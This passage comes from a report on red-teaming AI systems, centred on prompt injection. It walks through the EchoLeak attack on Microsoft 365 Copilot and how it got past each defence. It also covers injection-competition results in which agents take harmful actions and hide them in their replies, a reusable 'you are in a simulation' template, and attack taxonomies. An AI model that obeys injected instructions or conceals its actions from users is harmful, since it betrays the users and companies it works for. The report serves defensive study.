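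The analysis has four steps. Analysts first list the losses and the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss. For the invoice system, one loss is a payment to a thief, and a hazard is an unconfirmed bank account in the payment queue. Next they draw the control structure, which shows who directs what and what information comes back. The finance manager sets rules for the employee, the employee releases payments through the bank, and the assistant supplies part of the information on which the employee acts. In the third step they take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe:

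| How control can go wrong | In the invoice system |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action | The employee never pays a genuine supplier |
| Someone takes an action when it is unsafe | The employee pays into an unconfirmed account |
| Someone acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The employee pays first and telephones the supplier afterwards |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The manager lifts a hold on a suspicious account after one day |

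The last step is to ask why a sensible person would do any of these things. Often missing or misleading information has given the person a false picture. Suppose one employee updates a supplier's bank details after receiving a forged email. An hour later, the assistant correctly tells a second employee that the details on an invoice match the supplier's record. The second employee follows the rule to pay when the details match, and the money goes to a thief. The model's answer was true and the database stored what was entered, so, as with Hardy's compiler, a search for a broken component would find nothing. One remedy is to provide better information, such as the date of the record's last change beside the assistant's answer.

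STPA doesn't require an attacker, so the same analysis also covers honest mistakes. But it doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, and its results depend heavily on the diagram. If the analysts leave suppliers out of the diagram, they will probably miss the suppliers' losses too.

### The difficulty of a wider scope

Testing a system's whole social setting has no obvious end, and red teams have limited time. Scoring is also a problem, because reviewers who struggled to agree on whether a chatbot had said something bad will find it harder to agree on whether it has damaged its users' judgement. Sinha and colleagues advise bringing in psychologists or sociologists for such questions, which adds to the cost. Fixing what the team finds may be harder still, because a developer can retrain a model but has little control over how a customer's accounts department works. Majumdar and colleagues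 acknowledge that their programme needs tools that do not exist yet.

These are good reasons to ask narrower questions, but weaker reasons to go back to testing only the model, because broad instructions caused trouble in model tests too. Feffer and colleagues found that hurried testers with vague aims kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. They propose settling a list of questions for each exercise, including which version of the system is being tested, how much risk is acceptable and who is responsible for fixing the problems found.

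Public red teaming answers part of the criticism by changing who does the testing. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024. In a pilot with NIST, 457 people enrolled to test three models in everyday roles. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. A spoiler is a trivial harm, but graders can agree on whether one has occurred. In a second exercise, at a security conference, some of the best performers tested office software and judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful for that testing.

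The third exercise dealt more directly with the lack of cultural knowledge that had troubled the grader at Howard University. More than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that helped run all three exercises, think other countries could copy them. They give no figures for how many flaws developers later fixed.

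Google used a more controlled approach, which its technical report calls structured red teaming, to test its Gemini models. Testers checked whether breaches of the safety rules affected some demographic groups more than others. They drew on medical knowledge, fact-checking and personal experience, and compared failures under mild and determined attack. This makes coverage more deliberate than letting testers choose their own topics. Like most public exercises, though, it tests what the model writes, so it would miss cases where an employee trusts a wrong answer.

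The next DEF CON contest came closer to testing the institutions around a model. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), participants in 2024 worked on a single model, and the exercise focused on the process of reporting its flaws.

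## Prompt injection turns input data into instructions, 2022 to 2026

In tests of chat models, the attacker is usually the person typing. Once a model reads web pages, shared files or emails, the attacker can be someone who has never used the system. When the invoice company connects its assistant to the accounts mailbox, for example, a stranger can put text in front of the model by sending an email. If the model treats some of that text as an instruction, the stranger gains some control over what it does. This attack is called prompt injection, a term the independent researcher Simon Willison coined in 2022, according to VentureBeat.

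### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

Suppose an employee asks the assistant which invoices are due this week. The software around the model combines the company's standing instructions, the employee's question and the text of the emails that the mailbox tool returned, in that order. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model as a single sequence. The model repeatedly predicts the next token from all the tokens so far and adds it to the sequence. Some of the new tokens form an answer for the employee. Others may form a request to call a tool, which the software then carries out.

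Special markers in the sequence show where the company's instructions end and an email begins. But the markers are tokens too, and the model treats the text after them differently only because it learned to from examples. Nothing in the calculation stops a sentence in an email from affecting the output just as a sentence from the company would. The model has also been trained extensively to follow instructions, and an instruction looks much the same whoever wrote it.

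The company can add a rule to ignore any instructions in emails. This helps somewhat, but the rule is just more text for the model to weigh against the rest. It's also hard to follow literally, because a genuine supplier might write "please use our new postal address from June", and the assistant has to take notice to be useful. Whether it should act on such a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the employee wanted, which it can't tell from the words alone.

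Databases once had a similar problem, and engineers found a proper fix for it. Programs send databases commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a supplier's name in a search box. In an SQL injection, the visitor types punctuation that ends the name and then adds a command, which the database runs. The fix is the prepared statement. The program first sends a command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure. The program supplies the name only after that, so the database can't treat any part of it as a command. Processors have a comparable safeguard, which marks an area of memory as data and prevents the processor from running anything stored there.

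A language model has no step that fixes the structure before the data arrives. Developers can train it to give the company's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over anything in an email. This makes the model less likely to obey instructions in the email, but unlike a prepared statement, the training isn't guaranteed to work for every possible input.

### Direct and indirect injection

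In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the operator's instructions. Many jailbreaks work this way. In an indirect injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else, so the user is usually the victim.

Direct and indirect injection need different threat models. An employee who tricks the invoice assistant with a direct injection can see its replies and adjust the next attempt, but probably had access to the mailbox already. An outsider who sends an email may never see a reply and has to guess the assistant's instructions and tools. If the attack works, however, the outsider can use the employee's access through the assistant, which becomes a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

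Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues brought indirect prompt injection to wide attention in 2023 with *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They targeted Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the web page open in the user's browser. Hidden text on a page made the chatbot try to coax the user into giving their name, then offer a link that would send the name to the attacker. The user only had to open the page and start a conversation. Greshake and colleagues also attacked code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4, and warned that an injected model could pass the instructions on to other models. After these demonstrations, the list of possible attackers had to include anyone who could write something the model might retrieve.

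### EchoLeak

A model that obeys a stranger's email doesn't necessarily do any damage, because the attacker still needs a way to get something out. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed in 2025, found one. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files that they have access to. As *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the attack, the outsider had no access to Copilot and no help from anyone inside the company. It had four steps:

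1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something sensitive, and Copilot reads the attacker's email along with the confidential material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts an image in its reply. The image's web address contains the confidential text.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically, which sends the address, and the text inside it, to the attacker.

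Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim never has to open a link or an attachment. The employee still had to use Copilot, but only in an ordinary way.

Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind and built several defences. The attack had to get past each of them:

| Defence | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for prompt injections in incoming text | The email was worded as if it were addressed to the employee |
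| A filter that removed external links from Copilot's replies | The filter missed links written in a less common notation |
| A browser rule that allowed content only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft Teams address would fetch content from elsewhere |

The model's only error was following the instructions in the email. If the filter had recognised the second way of writing a link, or the page had not loaded images automatically, the confidential text would have stayed on the employee's screen. Microsoft could therefore close this route without making the model better at recognising instructions. The chain also complicates red-teaming, because testers who checked only whether Copilot followed the email would not have learned that the weakness could leak confidential text. If they had examined only the link filter, they might have seen no reason for Copilot to write such a link.

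### What a stranger can reach through the mailbox

The invoice assistant can now read the accounts mailbox and answer employees' questions, but it can't yet pay anyone. The earlier chat window was already somewhat exposed to indirect injection, since an invoice that an employee pasted in could contain hidden text, but the employee chose what to paste. Now an attacker can send text to the assistant with only the mailbox's address, which the company gives to every supplier.

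One email could make the assistant describe a changed bank account as routine, or leave another message, such as a warning from the bank, out of its summary. If the chat window loads images as Copilot's did, the email could also extract other suppliers' prices. The company's threat model therefore needs to include the chat window as a new exit point. The window seemed harmless when the assistant received only what the employee typed or pasted.

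The company's rule of telephoning suppliers before changing any bank details still works against injection, provided an employee compares the old details with the new ones. If the employee relies on the assistant to report changes, the same email can supply a false account number and instruct the assistant to report no change. Getting past the telephone check, which cost $40,000 in the earlier attack tree, would then cost only as much as writing an email that works.

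### The newest results

The major laboratories now publish injection results when they release a model, and attack success rates have fallen quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan with 1,810 indirect injections aimed at agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. Averaged over the scenarios, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

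Anthropic's models have done better on a similar Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, against 5.5% for its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes that model as the company's most robust so far on the benchmark. (Fable 5.2 followed in November.) The two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable, because the version of the test used for Opus 5 had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. Google has published less, and its report on Gemini 3 gave no absolute rates, according to VentureBeat.

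The number of attempts matters a great deal in these figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts the rate rose to 33.6%, and with 100 it reached 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

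1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts, fairly close to the measured figure, but over 99% for 100. The measured curve flattens much earlier, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost every attack. An average over scenarios can therefore hide a few that fail regularly, and a company would want to know whether its own use resembles one of those.

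Anthropic points out that an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes. TechFeed reports that a single attack attempt against Opus 5 has a 0.2% chance of success. At that rate, an email sent to a thousand companies with similar assistants could be expected to succeed about twice. This is only a rough estimate, since a real email might be much more or less effective than the average attack in the benchmark.

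### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The attacks in these tests came from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition that Gray Swan runs with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results of the first competition in March 2026, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, for prizes totalling $40,000. Of those attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

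The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent, partway through an ordinary task, reads something the attacker has partly written, such as an email, a product review or a code comment. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains the injection. The attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

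To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and give no sign in its final reply that anything had gone wrong. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. The requirement is realistic because users tend to read the final answer and ignore the long record of tool calls behind it. VentureBeat quotes Willison's view that it isn't fair to ask non-programmers to watch for signs of an injection.

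The published rates count only attempts in which the model took the harmful action and its reply concealed it, so they are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Its reply also met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5% (0.16 × 0.53). Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%. The invoice company would lose money on a payment to a thief even if the assistant mentioned it afterwards, so the rate of harmful action may be more relevant to the company.

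The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. The success rate would be 12.8% if only submissions counted. Dziemian and colleagues count all attempts, which better reflects the attackers' effort.

The participants had several advantages over a real attacker. They could see the whole conversation up to the injection, the tools the agent had used and the exact action they needed to cause. The organisers had asked vendors to switch off any filters around the models. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning disabled, which may have made them more vulnerable. When the researchers later tried a set of successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it. But participants had only one injection per conversation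 and couldn't build on the agent's reply.

Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection. That seems too strong, because the rates are averages over people of very different skill, and a small number of participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert with plenty of time might do much better than the average, even with less information. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so there was little sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. Persistent attackers succeeded even against the best model, Opus 4.5, which somebody broke in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

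### More capable models are not reliably safer

The competition offers only weak evidence that models that understand text better are also better at noticing when an email is trying to manipulate them. Dziemian and colleagues compared attackers' success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models were slightly harder to attack, but with only 13 models a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

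The pattern looked clearer within a single developer's range. Attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude's small model, 1.0% against the medium one and 0.5% against the large one. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than general capability. In an earlier and larger challenge, which Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2025, robustness also had little to do with a model's size or ability. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, using direct and indirect injections, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

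The researchers also tried 2,679 successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time, but those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, never worked on Opus 4.5. A red team that develops its attacks on a weak model to save money may therefore overestimate the safety of a strong one.

Some attacks needed hardly any adjustment. Attackers used one template to tell the model that it was inside a simulation and to present their text as the control panel. With small changes in wording, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. So many developers seem unlikely to have made the same isolated mistake, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how they all train models to follow instructions.

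### Whether training can solve the problem

The best argument for training models to resist injection is its results so far. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker rewarded for finding injections that work. In OpenAI's internal tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks already succeeded only about 0.05% of the time against Sol. When Claude Opus 5 was tested as a browser agent, no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browser agents.

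These numbers should be read with caution because GPT-Red also produced the attacks for OpenAI's internal tests, so the model may have learned that attacker's habits in particular. The Gray Swan attacks are a more independent check, and the improvement there was also large, from 27.0% to 8.5%, though on a different measure. In the browser test, if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty, and real attackers don't choose their methods at random.

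*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, is the most direct evidence against relying on reported rates. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each one adaptively, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The attacker benefits from moving second because a defender has to publish or release something fixed, which the attacker can then study for as long as necessary. Many defences for image classifiers had already failed in the same way.

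The laboratories haven't really disputed this, and several of the paper's researchers work for them. They have responded by training against adaptive attackers, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, and by continuing to pay for new attacks through competitions. This should make successful injections harder, but it can't show that none remain. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Vachhani (2026) notes in *When Guardrails Fail* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning.

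Dziemian and colleagues argue that developers also need defences in the system around the model, because attacks that work on so many models point to a problem that no single developer can train away. The later results weaken this argument a little, since newer models resist many of the attacks that worked in the competition. But the case for limits outside the model doesn't depend on how often injections succeed. These limits still restrict what the agent can do after an injection succeeds, when the model's training has already failed to prevent it.

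Some safeguards outside the model don't give that kind of assurance. VentureBeat reports a test in which attackers with 200 attempts broke Claude Opus 4.6 78.6% of the time without added safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. A filter that looks for injections has to classify text, so it can make mistakes much as the model does, and Copilot's filter did. Withholding a tool, or keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions, doesn't depend on classifying text correctly, but it also blocks useful work. For example, barring an assistant from acting on anything in an email prevents an emailed injection from manipulating a payment, but also stops the assistant from processing emailed invoices.

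The invoice company should use a model with a low injection rate and still assume that a malicious email will eventually succeed. The harm would then depend on what the assistant can do. As long as it can only read the mailbox and answer questions, the worst cases are probably a misled employee and some leaked prices.

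## Classifying vulnerabilities by model, software system and social setting, 2019 to 2026

When a malicious email fools the invoice assistant, the company has to work out what to fix and who can fix it. Lists of attacks on classifiers, chatbots or ordinary software each cover only part of the answer. Sinha and colleagues combine them by sorting the risks of AI systems into three layers: ordinary cybersecurity risks, technical risks specific to AI models, and risks involving people and society.

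Vulnerabilities fall into the same three groups according to where the weakness lies. Model-level weaknesses are in the trained model, and usually only the developer that trained it can reduce them. Software-system weaknesses are in the software and permissions around the model, which the application's builders control. Socio-technical weaknesses, such as over-reliance on the assistant, are in the people and institutions around the system, and fixing them is mostly a job for managers, who may know little about the software.

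### One email at three levels

Suppose a thief uses the injection described earlier, copying a real supplier's invoice but changing the account number and hiding an instruction to report that it has not changed. The assistant follows the instruction, and an employee pays the invoice.

| Level | Weakness | Who can fix it | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model treats text in an email as an instruction | The model's developer | Train the model to resist more injections |
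| Software system | Nothing except the model compares the account number with the supplier's record | The team that built the assistant | Add a short program that compares the number on each payment order with the record |
| Socio-technical | The employee relies on the assistant to report changes, so never telephones the supplier | The finance manager | Make employees check the number themselves before they pay |

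This theft requires all three weaknesses, so any one of the fixes could prevent it, but the fixes aren't equally dependable. Only the comparison program gives the same result whatever the email contains, and the manager's rule works only if busy employees follow it.

Sinha and colleagues point out that secure components can combine into a vulnerable system, and that a system with the right controls can be secure even if some of its components aren't. The second point matters most to the invoice company, which can't retrain its model. Many model weaknesses have no complete fix. A small code change often repairs an ordinary software flaw, but researchers have studied adversarial examples for over a decade with little progress. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise red teams to report an unfixable weakness as a class and each working attack as an instance of it. Security engineers already make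 this distinction with two public lists, CWE for types of software weakness and CVE for specific flaws in specific products.

### Microsoft's scheme and its harmless actors

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents the scheme Microsoft's AI red team uses to describe what it finds. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, some bare models and others complete applications. The scheme, which the team calls an ontology, has five parts: the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness and the impact. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and a technique is a method used at that stage. The team also records a procedure, which lists the steps needed to reproduce the attack.

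The actor doesn't have to be an attacker. The same weakness in the invoice assistant could cause harm in two quite different ways:

| Part | With a thief | With an honest supplier |
|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant, its mailbox and its chat window | The same |
| Actor | An outsider with a copied invoice | A supplier who has sent one invoice twice |
| Technique | Hidden instructions in an email | None: the supplier writes "please ignore my last message" |
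| Weakness | The model treats text in an email as an instruction | The same |
| Impact | The company pays the thief | The assistant ignores both invoices, and the supplier goes unpaid |

Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when someone deliberately extracts it. Most safety research nevertheless assumes an attacker. In one operation without an attacker, the team tested an image generator for gender bias by requesting pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying gender. They ran each request 50 times and labelled the results by hand. In another, testers posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond.

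They also recommend choosing an impact first and working back to the ways of causing it, much as STPA starts from losses. This keeps the team from spending time on attacks that wouldn't matter. For instance, a team doesn't need to test a small model with Base64-encoded instructions if the model can't decode them.

The operations also included attacks that no test of a model could have found. One product processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling audio and video. Testers uploaded a specially crafted file that made the server send requests to internal company systems they couldn't reach themselves. The developers fixed the problem by updating FFmpeg and cutting off its network access. The model played no part in this attack, so making it better at refusing requests would not have prevented it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an attack that better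 refusals would not have prevented, in which outside researchers reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using only the lengths of the tokens sent over the network.

In another operation, the model was one part of a longer attack. The testers wrote prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of the application's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Conversely, an attack that works on a model by itself may fail against a product that has filters around it.

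The scheme is less helpful with socio-technical weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in full, and they place the weakness in the model in four of them and in FFmpeg in the fifth. Even in a case about automated scams, where the impact is that a person is deceived, they list the weakness as insufficient safety training of the model. A team that used these records as a template might note that an employee paid a thief but not record the lack of a phone call to confirm the payment as a weakness.

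### Catalogues of techniques and risks

A red team that has found one attack can look for ideas for others in ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems, published by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and intends the two to complement each other. ATLAS lists techniques in a matrix with a column for each tactic, and also includes case studies and countermeasures.

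MITRE (2021) launched ATLAS with 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK, and 30 techniques. In August 2026, Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* gave totals of 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 more specific sub-techniques. The number of known techniques has more than tripled, but an attack on an AI system apparently goes through much the same stages as any other attack.

Critics had objected that academics staged some of the attacks that ATLAS presented as real. Since September 2025, each technique has carried a maturity level that reflects the evidence for its use (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the matrix by maturity and that MITRE updates it monthly. A company with little time could therefore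 start with the techniques that have the most evidence.

OWASP's two lists are shorter and describe risks to an application instead of an attacker's methods. OWASP (2026) published the latest list for language-model applications in August. It gives an explanation, attack scenarios and countermeasures for each risk, and is meant for developers and managers as well as security teams. More than 100 contributors worked for over a year on a separate list for agents, released in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the first list treats the model as a component of an application, and the second treats it as an actor that has tools and memory and can trigger other events. The names of the agent risks below come from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the agent list's leaders.

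| No. | Language-model applications (2026) | Agents (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
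| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human–agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Excessive agency means an application can do more than its job requires. Unbounded consumption lets an attacker run up huge computing costs. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect the databases that many applications use to look up relevant text.

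The 2026 ranking for applications gives three quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one quarter to incident data. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The vote and the incident data produced sharply different rankings for some risks. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, while misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top by incidents.

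OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, attributes the low incident count to the fact that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because it would also be low if victims never noticed the injections, or if the databases mostly recorded flaws in particular products rather than models' general tendency to follow stray instructions.

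The ranking also doesn't measure an individual company's risk. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, but the entry now covers chat windows that automatically load images from addresses in a model's reply. EchoLeak depended on this behaviour. If the invoice assistant's chat window does the same, improper output handling could be one of the first risks to fix.

An appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, CWE and the list for agents. A red team can therefore report an injection to developers as an OWASP risk and to security staff as an ATLAS technique. The appendix leaves out some schemes in use, including Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures and the five risk categories in guidance from the Five Eyes governments.

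### Four labels for each threat

"Memory poisoning" names the part of an agent that an attack changes, while "indirect prompt injection" names the way in. One attack can easily be both. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, deal with this by giving each threat four sets of labels:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

- *S* is the affected surface, meaning the part of the agent or the surrounding system that the attack affects, such as its reasoning, memory or tools.
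- *B* is the boundary where the attacker's information or authority enters or spreads, for example between a person and an agent or between two agents.
- *P* is the security property that the attack violates. Besides confidentiality and availability, these include goal integrity, which means that the agent pursues only the goal it is authorised to pursue.
- *A* is the architecture in which researchers have tested the threat, such as a single agent, a chain of agents or a group of equals.

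The thief's email affects the assistant's reasoning. It enters at the boundary between agent and tool, because the mailbox tool returns it. It violates goal integrity and also what Baek and colleagues call trust integrity, because the assistant gives a stranger's text the authority of an employee's request. The architecture is a single agent.

Two published attacks show why the boundary alone isn't enough. Both take place between agents:

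| | AiTM | MAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Intercepts messages between agents to make them change their answers to exam questions | Uses one agent to extract made-up personal details that another agent holds |
| Surface | Reasoning and planning | Memory and knowledge |
| Boundary | Agent to agent | Agent to agent |
| Property violated | Goal integrity and trust integrity | Confidentiality |
| Architecture | A chain of three agents | Four to six agents, all connected to each other |

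The two attacks would need different defences. Digital signatures could expose an altered message in AiTM, but they wouldn't help against MAMA, where the attacking agent sends its own messages as a member of the group. In wider tests, chains of agents were particularly vulnerable to AiTM but were among the arrangements that leaked least under MAMA. Baek and colleagues don't see these results as contradictory, because the attackers had different powers and the researchers measured different things. A company adding a second agent therefore has to decide which property it most needs to protect before it can choose a secure layout.

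Baek and colleagues used the scheme to organise 32 families of threats, drawn from 66 studies. To see how many of these threats anyone had tested, they selected 22 studies that attacked an agent and published at least some of their code, prompts, data or test scripts. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven evaluated a defence. Most of the attacks involved prompts, memory or tools, and far fewer involved human oversight or damage that lasts from one session to the next.

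Baek and colleagues reviewed only studies with public materials, so these figures don't show that the whole field has neglected groups of agents. A missing architecture label means only that none of those studies reported a test there. Someone planning to test the invoice agent and its bank-checking partner might reasonably start with the unlabelled combinations.

### Overlap between categories

Sotiropoulos illustrates human–agent trust exploitation, ninth on the list for agents, with a case similar to the invoice company's. A poisoned entry in an assistant's memory influences its check of a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance employee that the payment meets company policy, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment. The case would fit equally well under memory poisoning, which is sixth. This overlap matters little to a team looking for ideas, but it makes any count of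 attacks by category doubtful.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts 284 attacks from 98 sources into eight classes. To try to prevent overlap, it gives each attack one main class, based on the mechanism the attack can't work without. An email that simply contains instructions is a prompt injection. If the attack works only because the agent stores the text and recalls it later, it is memory poisoning. If the attacker manipulates a tool's description, it is a tool attack.

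Two people had classified the attacks independently before settling their differences. On the 159 attacks that could be compared, they chose the same class 78.6% of the time. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often use a corrected measure:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Truong-Le and colleagues report κ = 0.75, which implies a pₑ of about 0.14. This is a good result, far above the 0.32 that Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers reached when rating harmful conversations.

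But the two people often disagreed about what counted as an attack. Of the 367 attacks they listed between them, only 164 were on both lists, partly because one person split an attack that the other treated as a single item. The rules therefore work fairly well once everyone has agreed on the list of attacks, but Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement figure doesn't cover making that list. Their totals therefore depend heavily on how attacks are listed and split. Tool attacks are the largest class by number of attacks, with 70 against 57 for prompt injection, but prompt injection appears in 38 papers and tool attacks in only 21.

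The three levels also overlap. If an employee believes a convincing wrong answer, one reviewer might blame the model and another the company's staff training. Since the aim is to find fixes, a red team can record every level where somebody could have stopped the attack.

### The order of events

None of these labels shows the order of steps in an attack. OWASP's numbers indicate priority, and Baek and colleagues state that their labels don't represent sequence or cause. ATLAS comes closer because its tactics are stages, but a list of techniques still doesn't show how one led to another in a particular attack. When MITRE (2026) investigated attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, its researchers matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS and also diagrammed how the attacks progressed. This let them identify chokepoints, which are techniques that the attackers relied on and defenders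 could try to block.

Timing matters because many attacks do nothing when they arrive. The EchoLeak email had no effect until an employee asked Copilot a question, so a test that ended when the email reached the inbox would have found no harm. Truong-Le and colleagues therefore record separately where an attacker inserts something and what later activates it. They divide an attack into six stages:

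1. The attacker puts malicious content somewhere the agent may find it.
2. The agent comes across the content.
3. The agent takes it as an instruction or as evidence.
4. The agent acts on it.
5. The effects persist or spread.
6. Defenders detect the attack, contain it and recover.

Of the 34 attacks on memory or stored documents, 31 became active only when the agent retrieved the poisoned material. Some other patterns are less informative. For example, all 18 multi-agent attacks spread from one agent to another, but that is largely how the class was defined.

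A timeline would show the invoice company how long it has to stop the theft, which the categories leave out. If the thief's email arrives on Monday and an employee asks the assistant about the invoice on Thursday, the company has three days to find and remove the email before the assistant reads it. If the payment leaves on Friday, the company has another day to stop it.

### A branch of cyber red teaming or a separate craft

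Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Most AI systems are a model inside many layers of ordinary software, and attackers take the easiest way in, through either the model or the software. Cyber red teams also have established tools, rules of engagement and procedures for reporting flaws. They have already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, so AI could become another speciality.

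People who want to keep AI red-teaming separate from cybersecurity think AI is fundamentally different from other software. They propose dedicated centres for reporting AI flaws and separate programmes that pay outsiders for finding them. They say that adopting cybersecurity's procedures could impose the wrong structure on AI while the field is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that some of the supposed differences also exist within cybersecurity. It too has flaws that nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in computer processors. The industry blocks the known attacks where it can and adds safeguards that make new ones harder to carry out.

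Microsoft's experience gives some support to both sides. An ordinary security tester could have found the FFmpeg flaw, and an AI specialist who looked only at the model would have missed it. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers can usually reproduce a conventional security flaw and judge its severity fairly easily. A harmful reply may appear only occasionally, for reasons nobody understands, and reviewers may disagree about whether it is harmful. Testing for such replies takes repeated trials and often expert judges. A cyber red team could hire people with those skills, which is roughly what Sinha and colleagues recommend.

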